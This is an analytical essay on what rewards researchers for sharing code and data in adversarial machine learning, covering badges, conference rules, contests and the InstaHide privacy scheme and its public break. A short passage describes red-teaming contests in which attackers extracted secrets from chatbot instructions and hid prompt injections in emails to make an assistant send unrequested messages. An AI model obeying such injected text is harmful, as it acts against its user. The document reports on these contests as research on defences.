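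Zhang and Schaeffer's team seem to disagree. Zhang thinks the field rewards attacks too much, and Schaeffer's team thinks it rewards criticism too little. Both could be right, because they count different things. Zhang counts any demonstration that a kind of system has a weakness, and most of these don't embarrass a particular author. Schaeffer's team is concerned with refutations of named papers. A field could reward attacks in general but discourage refutations, and then giving attacks less attention would not help a researcher whose defence someone has just broken.

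### Who counts as the attacker

Zhang's sorting also raises the question of whom a defence protects. Zhang counted tools for avoiding facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but their users would call them protection. Glaze could also be counted as either an attack or a defence.

*Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examines how researchers use the labels "attacker" and "defender". It reviews 91 papers on attacks and defences from NeurIPS 2020, the first year in which the conference asked every author to discuss the wider effects of their work. Of the 88 papers that included such a statement, 62 treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the model was for. Thirty-eight of the statements described attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and 42 took no clear position.

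Authors may write what they think reviewers want in such statements, and 58 of the 88 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions. The attackers these statements describe are also mostly people who would misuse a method, not colleagues who publish a refutation. But if researchers habitually treat the person who makes a model fail as the wrongdoer, they may also view critics with some suspicion.

*Adversarial for Good?* argues that if police use a face recognition system to track protesters, someone who defeats it may be doing good, and its designers have less claim to sympathy. A case for restraint based on harm to a model's makers therefore depends on what the model does. The case is strongest for a research prototype with no users, because a public attack can hurt a student and protects nobody from immediate harm. It is weakest when people can't refuse a product, and the owner of such a product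 would gain most from a rule against public criticism.

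## Whether sharing pays, and which rewards increase it

Even researchers who fear that someone will publicly break their defense may gain by releasing their code. Others may reuse and cite the work, and some journals, conferences and funders reward or require release. These gains may or may not outweigh the drawbacks of sharing.

### A simple model

Suppose a researcher thinks only about their own career. They will share a defence if

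$$g + r > w + qL + s$$

Here $g$ is the credit the researcher gets when others reuse the work, and $r$ is any added reward, such as a prize. Among the drawbacks, $w$ is the work of preparing a release, and $s$ is the loss if rivals use the material to publish first. $L$ is the damage to the researcher's reputation if someone finds a serious flaw, and $q$ is how much the release raises the chance of that. Only the increase counts, because critics can sometimes find flaws without the release by rebuilding a defence from the paper.

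Nobody has measured these quantities on a single scale, so the following numbers are invented. Let $g = 2$, $w = 3$, $q = 0.3$, $L = 5$ and $s = 0.5$. The downsides of sharing add up to $3 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.5 = 5$, so the researcher shares only for an added reward above 3. If the loss from a public break were 1 instead of 5, the downsides would add up to 3.8, and any added reward above 1.8 would be enough.

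The two cases involve the same code and differ only in how colleagues and hiring committees treat someone whose defence has failed, so the norms of public criticism set $L$. A field that regards breaks as routine can get the same amount of sharing with smaller rewards.

These norms matter more as testing gets easier. If AI agents attack every defence with public code, $q$ might rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The reward needed would then rise from 3 to 5.5 if the loss from a break is 5, but only from 1.8 to 2.3 if the loss is 1.

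The chance of a flaw also differs between researchers. Someone with a very sound defence might face a $q$ of only 0.05, and would share for a reward above 1.75 even if a break meant a loss of 5. A reward of 2 would persuade this person but not a colleague with a $q$ of 0.3. Papers with public code will then be better on average than papers without it, and might have earned more credit anyway, which complicates any attempt to measure $g$.

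### Whether shared work earns more citations

Most studies of the credit for sharing count citations. In one of the largest, Colavizza, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2025), in *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations*, examined publications from 2020 to 2022 with at least one author based in France. About 338,000 had complete enough records for the main calculation, which fits an equation of this form:

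$$\log(c+1) = a + b_D D + b_S S + \text{controls}$$

Here $c$ is the number of citations, $D$ is 1 if the authors shared data and 0 if not, and $S$ is defined the same way for software. The controls include publication date, field, and the numbers of authors and references. The estimate for $b_D$ was 0.134. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means papers with shared data had about $e^{0.134} - 1$, or 14.3%, more citations than otherwise similar papers. For software the figure was 13.5%.

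The average publication in the full collection had 11 citations and the median had 2, so a 14% gain usually amounts to one or two citations at most. The gain was smaller in computing, where journal articles with shared data had 6.5% more citations and those with shared software had 5.3% more. These two figures exclude conference papers, where most work on adversarial examples is published.

Estimates of the citation gain also vary widely between studies. In *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints*, Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues (2024) examined 121,999 articles, most of them from the open-access publisher PLOS. They found 4.3% more citations for articles whose data were shared in an online repository, and no significant gain for sharing code, overall or in any single field. An earlier study of about half a million articles, also led by Colavizza, had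 estimated a 25% gain for sharing data.

Of the two newer studies, only the 2024 one controlled for authors' past success, measured by their average h-index (a researcher with ten papers cited at least ten times each has an h-index of at least 10). The French records did not allow this, so the 14.3% may partly reflect well-known authors sharing more often. PLOS also requires most of its authors to share data, which could make the gain look smaller in the 2024 study. PLOS funded both studies and employed several of the researchers, but both teams published their data and code.

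Colavizza and colleagues (2024) cite a review that found 22 studies reporting a link between open data and citations, none of which confirmed that sharing was the cause. Comparing each paper's citations before and after sharing gives more convincing evidence. Colavizza and colleagues mention one such study, in which monthly citations rose after authors made their code public, but citations to a recent paper often rise anyway.

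### Credit for data in security research

The evidence closest to adversarial machine learning comes from computer security. Zheng, Robbins and colleagues (2018), in *Cybersecurity Research Datasets*, examined 965 papers published between 2012 and 2016. About three quarters of the existing datasets that researchers used were public, but researchers published only about 20% of the datasets they created. That share did not grow over the five years.

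Zheng and colleagues found that papers whose authors created and published a dataset received a median of 14.2 citations a year, compared with 9.3 for papers whose authors kept their new dataset private and 10 for papers that used only existing data or none. An advantage remained after they allowed for a paper's age, the conference and the type of data. They call this a robust correlation but stress that it doesn't prove causation. They had no measure of the authors' reputation, so part of the gap may arise because stronger teams share more.

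If the gap were entirely due to sharing, many researchers would be passing up about five citations a year. Perhaps they don't know about the advantage, or the drawbacks outweigh it. Zheng and colleagues take the first view and call the advantage an under-appreciated incentive. But the gain is an average, and researchers whose data would attract little interest may be right to expect less from sharing.

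Citations are also a poor measure of reuse. In *Data to Infinity and Beyond*, Crowder, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 948 papers from 2019 to 2023 that presented a new dataset as a main contribution, and could open the data from 265. They then checked reuse of the datasets whose papers had at least 20 citations. Nobody had reused 41% of these, and the median for the rest was two reuses. Many readers had evidently cited the papers for their findings without using the data.

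Poor documentation explains some of this. An independent researcher could not understand 16% of the accessible datasets even with the paper, and needed the paper to understand another 44%. Better instructions would make reuse more likely, but they take time to write, so an author who wants a larger $g$ usually has to accept a larger $w$.

In software engineering, the Mining Software Repositories conference publishes papers whose purpose is to describe a dataset. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) reports that these papers receive fewer citations each than the conference's other papers. One dataset was an exception, and its curators updated it regularly and answered users' bug reports. This maintenance seems to have attracted continuing citations, which seem in turn to have encouraged the curators to keep maintaining it.

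A critic who breaks a defence has to cite it, as do later authors who mention the failure, and these citations count the same as approving ones. Designers who share their code may therefore gain citations partly because others have broken their defences, and no study of the citation advantage separates these citations from approving ones.

### Open-data badges

If ordinary credit is too small, somebody can add a reward. The cheapest is a badge that a journal prints on articles whose data are in a public archive. *Psychological Science* began awarding badges in January 2014. Mallory Kidwell and colleagues (2016) compared its articles before and after that date with articles in similar journals that had no badges. Before the change, fewer than 3% of its articles reported open data. Over the whole period after the change, 23% did, and the share reached 39% in the first half of 2015, while the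 other journals stayed at their low starting rates.

The badges may not explain all of the increase in sharing. *Psychological Science* also changed other reporting rules at the time, and psychologists were arguing fiercely about results that failed to replicate. Researchers who already liked to share may also have started submitting there.

Anisa Rowhani-Farid and colleagues (2020) ruled out these explanations with a randomized trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*. They randomly split 160 articles into two groups of 80. They emailed authors in one group to offer a badge if they shared their data, and sent the other group a similar email without the offer. Each group shared two datasets in total.

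The trial included too few datasets to rule out a moderate benefit. Its estimate of the badge's effect on the odds of sharing ranged from a tenfold fall to a ninefold rise. But from a starting rate of 2.5%, even a ninefold rise in the odds would bring sharing to only about 19%, half the level that *Psychological Science* reached. Medical researchers also hold patients' records, which take far more work to release safely than volunteers' answers in a psychology experiment. Because $r$ is small for a badge, it can only persuade people who were already close to sharing.

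### Artefact evaluation at security conferences

Security conferences award badges based on tests of a paper's code and data. Once a conference accepts a paper, its authors may submit these to a committee of volunteers, who try to run them. Under the common scheme, one badge certifies that the code and data are publicly available, another that the code works, and a third that it reproduces the paper's results. ACSAC and WiSec, two conferences on applied security, introduced these committees in 2017. USENIX Security followed in 2020, ACM CCS in 2023 and NDSS in 2024. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* that all the leading security conferences now have such a process.

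Many authors take part in artefact evaluation. *Security Conferences*, a web page of statistics, lists 38 evaluated artefacts at NDSS in 2024, 63 in 2025 and 114 in 2026. Of the 114, 70 earned the badge for reproduced results. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* counts 2,170 evaluated artefacts at eight security conferences between 2017 and 2026, but attributes much of security's lead over computer systems research to more conferences joining. These figures don't show how many authors would have released their code anyway.

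Olszewski and colleagues tested the effect of evaluation on sharing in their 2023 study of 744 papers on machine learning in security. They compared the proportion of papers with public code before 2020 with the proportion from 2020 onwards, then shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. It did so in 6.8% of the shuffles, so they concluded that evaluation had not significantly increased sharing.

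That comparison was a weak test because it pooled four conferences, and only USENIX Security evaluated artefacts during the study period. Pooling could have hidden a real increase there. At USENIX, code that had passed through the committee seemed to run more often than code that had not, though the sample was too small for a statistical test. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites the study as evidence that evaluation improved neither the availability of code nor how well it worked, but the finding supports only the claim about availability.

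The 2025 follow-up by Olszewski and colleagues had a better comparison, setting ACSAC and WiSec against AsiaCCS and Euro S&P, two similar conferences without an artefact evaluation committee. Across all four conferences, the share of papers with public artefacts rose from about 3% in 2013 to about 50% in 2023. Some of that increase must therefore come from a general change in habits. Of the two conferences with committees, ACSAC had the highest share of artefacts that the team could get to run (40%) and WiSec the lowest (20%). The share was 36% at Euro S&P and 29% at AsiaCCS.

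At ACSAC, code that had gone through evaluation ran more often than code that had not, by somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the team found no clear difference. They point to how the committees worked. ACSAC's evaluators spent about a month working with authors, reporting problems and trying again after each repair, whereas WiSec's evaluators ran what they received and announced a result. Authors with tidy code may also be more willing to submit it, which would produce a gap even if the committee did nothing. But ACSAC's repair process makes it plausible that its committee did improve the code.

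Badges are a limited reward for openness about defences. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* points out that authors can decline evaluation without penalty, and that evaluation usually happens too late to affect acceptance. Committees also run the authors' own tests, so a defence with a weak test can earn every badge. The designer gets the full reward and faces the added risk of a break only if a critic later examines the defence.

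Badges have not done much for reuse either. According to the position paper *Living Artifacts*, a decade of evaluation has made artefacts better and more available, but has not yet led other teams to build on them. In the model's terms, evaluation adds to $r$ and leaves $g$ about where it was. It also takes up other people's time. ReproDB lists 2,223 places on the security committees, about one for every artefact evaluated. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* proposes tools to reduce that burden. In its tests, they automatically discarded most submissions without runnable code and set up a working environment for many of the others.

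### Conference rules

When a conference requires code with every paper, publication becomes the reward for sharing it. Most academics value publication far more than a badge, so such a rule can get people to share code even when sharing is a large burden or they expect harsh criticism.

In 2019, NeurIPS asked for code with accepted papers but did not require it. Joelle Pineau and colleagues later reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. Since 2021, authors have also had to complete a checklist that asks whether they provide code and data. They may answer no and explain why, and reviewers can't reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to its contribution.

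The increase at NeurIPS came within one year, which suggests the request had some effect. But there was no comparison group, and machine learning researchers were already sharing more code every year. Authors also knew that reviewers could see whether they had supplied code, so some may have complied for the unofficial reward of a better chance of acceptance.

Security conferences have recently become stricter about sharing artefacts. Crowder and colleagues trace the change to the Internet Measurement Conference, which since 2023 has required authors to make their artefacts available or give a "legitimate reason" for withholding them. In 2024 ACM CCS required authors to let reviewers see their artefacts, and in 2025 USENIX Security required authors whose papers were accepted to publish theirs or justify an exception.

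For its 2026 conference, USENIX asks authors to submit their artefacts with the paper or give a convincing explanation for not sharing them. The committee then checks that the artefacts of accepted papers are available, but authors can choose whether to have them run. IEEE S&P, where both AI-Guardian and Sabre appeared, only "strongly encouraged" researchers with accepted papers to share artefacts for its 2026 meeting. Researchers who don't want to publish their code can therefore still submit a defence to a leading security conference.

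These rules are too recent for good studies of their effects. Future studies could usefully compare USENIX Security with IEEE S&P, whose rules differ, provided that authors who dislike sharing don't move from one to the other.

### Journal and funder requirements

Journals in other fields have required data sharing for longer, and evidence from them favours firm rules. The psychology journal *Cognition* introduced a requirement in 2015. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2018) found that the share of its articles stating that data were available rose from 25% before the rule to 78% after it. Among the articles with such a statement, the share with data that others could reuse rose from 22% to 62%, which is the 40-point increase that Crowder and colleagues cite.

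Multiplying the proportions for the two steps shows that about 6% of articles came with data an outsider could use before the rule ($0.25 \times 0.22$), and about 48% did afterwards ($0.78 \times 0.62$). This is a large increase, but about half the articles still lacked usable data even though the journal's policy was mandatory.

Weaker policies seem to do much less. In 2013, Timothy Vines and colleagues compared biology journals with different rules for one type of genetic data. If a journal required authors to archive their data and state in the article where they were, the odds of finding the data online were almost a thousand times higher than at a journal with no policy. Journals with less strict policies did only slightly better than those with none. Authors chose where to publish, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of strict policies, but a difference that large is hard to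 explain by that choice alone.

Funders have less direct control. The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has required applicants since January 2023 to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data. This makes refusal harder, and it also lowers $w$ because applicants may include the costs in their budgets. France has had a national open-science policy since 2018. Colavizza and colleagues report that open data there rose modestly, from 16% to 25% by 2023, though other causes could explain the increase.

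Grant rules also can't cover everyone who works on adversarial machine learning, because many of the field's papers come from company laboratories that don't depend on public grants. Conference rules apply to company researchers too, but a company can decide not to publish.

### A track for datasets

Since 2021, NeurIPS has offered another kind of reward, a track for papers about datasets and benchmarks. Before that, a researcher who had spent a year collecting attack data usually also needed a new method or a surprising result to publish at a leading machine learning conference. Now researchers can publish the dataset itself as a paper that hiring committees recognise.

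The conditions have become stricter over time. Under the 2025 rules, reviewers had to be able to get the data and code at submission without asking anyone for them. Authors also had to describe the dataset in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format that lets programs load the dataset without special code. Organisers could reject a paper without review if its authors ignored these requirements.

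Researchers have responded to the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, which received 985 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. These figures overstate how much extra data the track has produced, because total submissions to NeurIPS also grew quickly and some of these papers would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But both RobustBench and JailbreakBench appeared in the track, so it has rewarded people who build shared resources in this field.

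It is harder to tell whether such recognition creates data that would not otherwise exist. Researchers who measure the internet have offered an award for new datasets, open only to authors who publish their data. In the papers that Crowder and colleagues studied, 53 of 163 from that community (33%) stated that their data were publicly available, only slightly more than the 135 of 451 (30%) among other security papers with new datasets. A datasets track rewards more people than an award does, because every accepted paper counts towards a career.

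The track does little for researchers who have just published a defence elsewhere, because a trained model and its code aren't a new dataset, and they already have a publication. The track mainly rewards people who collect others' defences or record attacks on them. They have less to fear than the designers if a defence is broken, and may even welcome the break as a result for their benchmark.

### Paying both attackers and defenders

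A contest can make openness a condition of entry and pay both attackers and defenders. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a contest. Each defence is a program that labels a photograph "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains if it isn't sure. It fails if it confidently mislabels even one image that people agree is obvious.

Attackers could submit any image, with no limit on changes to pixels. Because there was no original photograph to supply the correct label, at least three human judges had to examine each image, and the image didn't count if any of them was unsure. A program also had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so a designer couldn't win with one that always abstained.

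Designers had to submit everything, including the training code, the program that classifies images and the trained weights. The code had to be readable and run in a standard software container. The organisers would publish each eligible defence, but attackers could win money only by breaking a "staked" one, meaning one that somebody had put up a prize for breaking. A review board would stake the most promising entries every few weeks.

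At the end of each week, the organisers would publish every image that attackers had submitted against the staked defences, then send them to the judges. The first team to break a defence would receive a small prize, shared with any other teams that broke it in the same week. Designers could appeal if they thought an image was ambiguous. New defences would have to withstand all the images already published.

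Half of the prize money was for attackers, and the other half was for the first defence to survive 90 days after staking. This split would give critics a reason to test defences they might otherwise ignore, and designers a reason to release code that critics could use. Losing would probably also hurt less, since everyone entered expecting attacks and most defences were likely to fall.

Designers could also stake their own defence. If somebody broke it, the attacker kept the stake, and if nobody did, the designers got it back along with their share of the main prize. With a stake $c$, a prize $P$ and a chance $p$ that the defence breaks, this is worth doing when

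$$(1-p)P > pc$$

If the prize is 20 times the stake, entering a defence is profitable on average unless its chance of being broken is above about 95%. Staking one's own money would therefore be weak evidence of confidence unless the stake was large, and the organisers would still need the entry conditions to keep out hopeless defences.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks before they offered the prizes. They wrote a trivial defence to show that doing well in the warm-up would mean little. It added random noise to each image and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1, which stopped two of the three attacks without making the model any safer. The paid contest between attackers and defenders apparently never opened, so nobody knows whether the prizes would have attracted strong defences or just kept attackers busy with weak ones.

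Later contests on language models have put parts of the idea into practice. At SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, teams built defences to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret in its instructions, then attacked one another's defences. Attackers got past every defence at least once. The organisers, led by Edoardo Debenedetti, released more than 137,000 of the attack conversations.

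Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which ran from December 2024 into 2025, offered $10,000 in prizes. Entrants hid prompt injections in emails to try to make an AI assistant send a message its user had not requested. Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) published the contest's code and all 208,095 distinct submissions, from 839 participants. The contest showed that prizes can produce a large public collection of attack data, but it offered no reward for releasing one's own defence, because the organisers supplied the defences and only attackers could win money.

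The organisers of such contests do most of the work of releasing entries, and participants know from the start that their entries may become public. Participants therefore don't have to weigh the same drawbacks as an author deciding whether to share data from a finished paper. That makes contests a good source of attack data, but they offer little evidence about how to persuade such an author to share.

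### Which rewards have worked, and on whom

The evidence for each instrument comes from a different group of people, and nobody has tested any of the instruments specifically on people who design defences.

| Instrument | People studied | Effect on sharing | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-data badge | Authors in one psychology journal | Large rise | Other changes at the same time |
| Open-data badge | Authors in one medical journal | None found | Small trial |
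| Artefact evaluation | Authors at security conferences | Code runs more often at ACSAC; no proven rise in sharing | Authors choose whether to take part |
| Request for code | Authors accepted by NeurIPS | Rise from about half to three quarters | No comparison group |
| Strict journal rule | Psychologists and biologists | Large rise | Authors choose the journal |
| Datasets track | Builders of datasets and benchmarks | Many more submissions | Some would have published elsewhere |
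| Contest prizes | Attackers of language models | Large public collections of attacks | Little reward for designers of defences |

Strict rules have the best record of increasing sharing. They also work on authors who wouldn't share for a badge, because the threat of rejection outweighs drawbacks that a badge doesn't. But a rule can only require authors to publish something. Those who would still lose a lot if someone broke their defense can release code that is hard to run, or find a reason for an exception.

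Reducing $L$ may therefore take fewer resources than continuing to raise $r$. In the invented example, cutting $L$, the loss from a break, from 5 to 1 encouraged release as much as adding 1.2 to the reward, and it required no prize money or committee. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), who include several industry specialists, argue for something similar in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. After reviewing 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences, they called for a "just culture" for releasing source code. In fields such as aviation safety, where the term originated, it means that people who report honest mistakes should not be punished for them.

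## Whether public criticism corrects the record or discourages sharing

Publishing a successful attack is meant to correct the record, but if it also hurts the people who shared their work, others may stop sharing. A dispute from late 2020 is relevant to both effects. Researchers had released the code for their privacy scheme and set a public challenge, and one of the critics who beat the challenge then published a harsh post about them.

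### The InstaHide scheme

Hospitals may want to train a model together without showing one another their patients' scans. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own data and sends only gradients to a central server, but attackers can sometimes rebuild images from the gradients. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song et al., 2020) proposed disguising the images before training. Yangsibo Huang, a doctoral student at Princeton, wrote the paper with three more senior researchers, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora.

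InstaHide blends a private image with several others, usually one more private image and the rest from a large public collection. It then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values:

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k)$$

$x_1$ to $x_k$ are the images, with pixel values centred on zero, and the $\lambda$s are random weights that add up to 1. The mask $\sigma$ is a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s, one for each pixel value, and $\circ$ multiplies each value by its sign. The result looks like coloured noise, but a model can still learn from it. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on such images reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training and comes with a mathematical privacy guarantee, had reached 72.0%.

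InstaHide had no such guarantee. Its designers conjectured that an attacker would have to search combinations of public images, which takes about $N^{k-2}$ steps for $N$ public images. With ten million images and $k = 4$, that is $10^{14}$ steps.

### The challenge and the break

Arora (2020) presented InstaHide publicly on 25 June in a talk, *Instance-Hiding Schemes for Private Distributed Learning*. Huang and colleagues listed the release of a challenge dataset among their contributions in the July conference abstract. But according to Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, they did not release the challenge and the source code until four months after they began presenting the work. Until then, he writes, nobody could say with any certainty that InstaHide was insecure.

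Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) posted 5,000 encoded images on the challenge's web page, having encoded each of 100 private images 50 times with $k = 6$. An attack would succeed if it substantially recovered a significant fraction of the originals. They added the images' labels on 19 October. Carlini says that he and seven colleagues solved the challenge the week after its release. He and his colleagues sent the designers a draft of their paper on 3 November.

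Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2021) describe the attack in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* The signs are random and carry no information, so the attackers kept only the size of each pixel value. They then trained a neural network to detect whether two encoded images contained the same private image, with 91% accuracy on new examples. They used its output to sort the 5,000 images into 100 groups, one for each original. InstaHide blends the labels with the same weights as the images, so the labels revealed most of the weights. Finally, they searched for the 100 pictures that best explained all the encodings, treating the public images as random noise. Once the network was trained, the challenge took them less than an hour.

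Carlini and colleagues also found a bug in the code, which drew its random choices from an ordinary random number generator with about four billion possible starting points. They tried every starting point in 120 hours of processor time and recovered the private images exactly. They call the bug easy to fix, but it was useful to them because the designers had never published the originals, and they could use the exact copies to see how good the main attack was.

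The released code would have been enough to test the idea, and the attackers also encoded and recovered pictures of their own. But the designers could have objected that the attackers had chosen weak settings, which they couldn't say about a test dataset they had made themselves.

Private advice had achieved less. Before InstaHide was broken, Florian Tramèr, who later helped break it, suggested training a network to restore the missing signs. The InstaHide team tried this, corrected only about half of the flipped signs, and concluded that the scheme could withstand the attack. In the final attack paper, Tramèr and the other critics used the same idea to recover images that had been encoded only once. Their test was easier because they mixed four images instead of six and drew them all from one collection. Even so, designers who test a critic's suggestion on their own work have little reason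 to keep trying when it fails.

### The designers' reply

Arora replied on a blog that the scheme was never meant to be "a mission-critical encryption like RSA". Carlini objected that the paper did not say this and that Arora said it only after the scheme was broken.

Huang and colleagues replied at greater length in a revised version of their paper. They accept that the attack recovers the challenge images with high fidelity, but say that its running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, that it can't attack a single encoded image, and that in federated learning an attacker would see only gradients. They describe the challenge as a test of InstaHide in its most vulnerable use.

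Huang, Song and colleagues estimate in their slides *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data* (2020, updated 2021) that attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take more than 2,000 hours on a graphics processor. Carlini puts the rent for 12 such hours at under $20, so the whole attack would cost roughly $3,300. That cost might protect holiday photos, but it is small for someone who wants 50,000 medical scans.

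The published attack paper also weakens the point about single images. With $k = 4$, the critics identified all the public images mixed into an encoding in 69% of cases, and could then subtract them to recover the private image almost perfectly. The attack requires the whole public collection, which is a strong assumption, though the designers had recommended using public images. Mixing in more images didn't help the defense either, because the sum of many public images behaves more like the random noise that the attack assumes.

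The break narrowed the claim for InstaHide but left open whether it could protect data in federated learning. A year later, in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) pointed out that neither side had tested InstaHide in that setting. They tested it and concluded that suitable combinations of defences could resist the best attacks of the time with little loss of accuracy.

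Carlini's main complaint, that InstaHide made no refutable claim because the paper never defined privacy, is a little too strong, at least for the revised paper. There, the designers conjecture that an attacker who holds every encoding of every private image would find it hard to tell which encodings came from the same image. The attack identified which ones did, but the designers had never stated how much work counted as "hard", so they could accept the attack and still dispute that it had broken anything. The critics end their paper by asking for "precise and falsifiable privacy claims".

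### The prize and the post

Nokia (2020) awarded InstaHide second place and $50,000 in the Bell Labs Prize, a competition for disruptive inventions that drew 208 proposals, at an online ceremony on 3 December 2020. The Bell Labs researcher who presented the award said he didn't understand how InstaHide was secure, but "it works nonetheless". Carlini had not planned to go beyond the attack paper, but the ceremony changed his mind.

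Carlini's post appeared two days later and gives this account of the exchange.

| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November | The critics send the designers a draft of their paper |
| 8 November | They submit a solution based on the random-number bug |
| 10 November | They send the code for it |
| 11–12 November | The designers publish their reply and ask questions about the attack |
| 18 November | The critics ask whether the designers have accepted their solution, and get no answer |
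| 30 November | They file a bug report, and again get no answer |
| 3 December | They submit a solution that doesn't need the bug; Nokia announces the prize |
| 4 December | The designers reply |
| 5 December | Carlini publishes the post |
| 6 December | Carlini adds that the designers have listed the solution on the challenge page |
| 7 December | Carlini adds that the designers had told the prize committee about the attack |

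In the post, Carlini calls the award "a grave error" and criticizes almost every part of the paper except the student's work. He commends the first author for careful experiments, clear writing and correct code, and writes that "everything a first author should be expected to do has been done flawlessly". He names only Arora, the senior author. As with his later post about Sabre, he published this one on his website after private messages had stalled.

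Some of the post's criticisms are easy to check. Flipping signs at random hides exactly as much information as deleting them, and Carlini shows a picture of a cat that is still easy to recognize without the signs. He also points out that the paper's theorem shows only that some images are hard to recover, not that ordinary ones are.

But he also writes that the designers made the scheme complicated for show, so that it would resemble the one-time pad, a perfectly secure cipher. No attack can test that claim about motives. The revised paper explains in a footnote that flipping signs amounts to keeping only absolute values, and that the team preferred to speak of flips because this would be more useful in later extensions. The comparison with a cipher may have impressed the judges, but the designers didn't hide how simple the step was.

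### What the post added

The attack paper had already corrected most of the record by the time the post appeared. The designers had replied publicly and acknowledged that the attack worked on their challenge. They updated the challenge page within a day of the post, almost four weeks after receiving the first working code, so the post may have hurried them. But they had already answered the critics the day before, so they might have updated the page that weekend anyway.

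The prize did not change. In a Princeton news item of 22 December, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*, Schultz (2020) celebrated the award without mentioning the attack or that critics had recovered all 100 images in the challenge. The designers do say in the item that InstaHide might not resist every attack, and Song explains that the question is how quickly someone can break a system and what follows, which is more modest than the claim of $10^{14}$ steps.

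Carlini had suspected that an earlier challenge would have kept InstaHide from winning the prize. This now seems less likely, because he wrote in a note added on 7 December that the committee had known about the attack and chosen InstaHide anyway. If the award was a mistake, it was made by judges who had the evidence and weighed it differently, so publicizing the attack more widely could not have corrected it in time.

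The post reached people who would never read a paper on instance encoding, and it explained in plain words what a privacy claim should contain. It also did some harm. For two days it criticized the designers for not withdrawing their entry from the competition but didn't mention that they had told the committee about the attack. A message to Arora before publication would have caught the omission. Carlini dated both corrections and left the original sentences in place, so readers can see what he got wrong. Despite the praise, a doctoral student's first well-known paper now came with a widely read post that compared its claims to pseudoscience.

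Huang kept working in the same area. The 2021 study tests attacks as sceptically as Carlini had tested InstaHide, and Huang and the other authors published their code. One case proves little, but here the researchers criticized in public kept sharing.

### Whether people go on citing broken work

Researchers also went on working with InstaHide. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, still called it state of the art months after the break. They showed that routine changes to the training images would defeat Carlini's attack, then designed another attack that worked even on images changed in this way. Carlini's own team had also called InstaHide state of the art. So later citations don't show that people believed the original claim, and some come from further attempts to break it.

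Other fields have studied citations to refuted papers more carefully than machine learning, which seems to have no systematic study of them. Schaeffer and colleagues offer examples, including the critique that drew 2% as many citations as the paper it answered. Another example is the 2014 paper on Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers. Researchers have cited the paper nearly 14,000 times, although its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible. A reader has to piece together comments from several websites to find this out.

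Schaeffer and colleagues also give an example of an error that spread to other papers. OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far a language model moves from its original behaviour when it generates several answers and keeps the best one. They presented the formula as exact, but it gives only a loose upper limit. Other teams then used it to study what happens when models are trained too hard on a reward. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked how the correct calculation would change the original results.

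Psychology has better data because large projects there repeated many published experiments at once. Paul von Hippel (2022) tracked citations of 98 articles from 2008 whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate, publishing the results in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt.

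Researchers who cite a study after it fails to replicate could be citing it as a warning. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy checked how often such citations mention the failure, using replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged it. The findings that failed were also cited more than those that replicated, possibly because surprising results attract attention and are more often wrong.

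Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) read articles that cited four well-known psychological findings that large replication teams had strongly contradicted. After the replications, favourable citations fell and unfavourable ones rose, both slightly, but most articles that cited the original study did not mention the replication. About half of the articles that mentioned the replication but still cited the original favourably gave a reason for doing so.

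A formal retraction reduces citations much more than a published refutation does. Jeffrey Furman and colleagues reported in 2012 that biomedical papers lost about 65% of their yearly citations after retraction. Some of the difference comes from how bad the papers were, since retracted papers often involve fraud or undisputed errors. But a retraction notice is also attached to the article, where it is hard to miss, while a refutation usually appears somewhere else.

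Where a refutation appears may matter more than how harshly it is written. This supports the part of the proposed refutations track that would link each critique to the paper it criticizes. RobustBench already does something similar for image models by listing the lowest accuracy anyone has measured beside the standard score. The InstaHide designers also list successful attacks on their challenge page, so people who download the challenge will see them whether or not they read Carlini's work.

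Citations are weak evidence that people use a defence. Nobody seems to have checked how often people build broken defences into real systems, and there is no sign that any hospital adopted InstaHide. When a tool has users, its makers have their own reason to respond to attacks, as the Glaze team did when it released a new version after one.

### What researchers lose when their work fails

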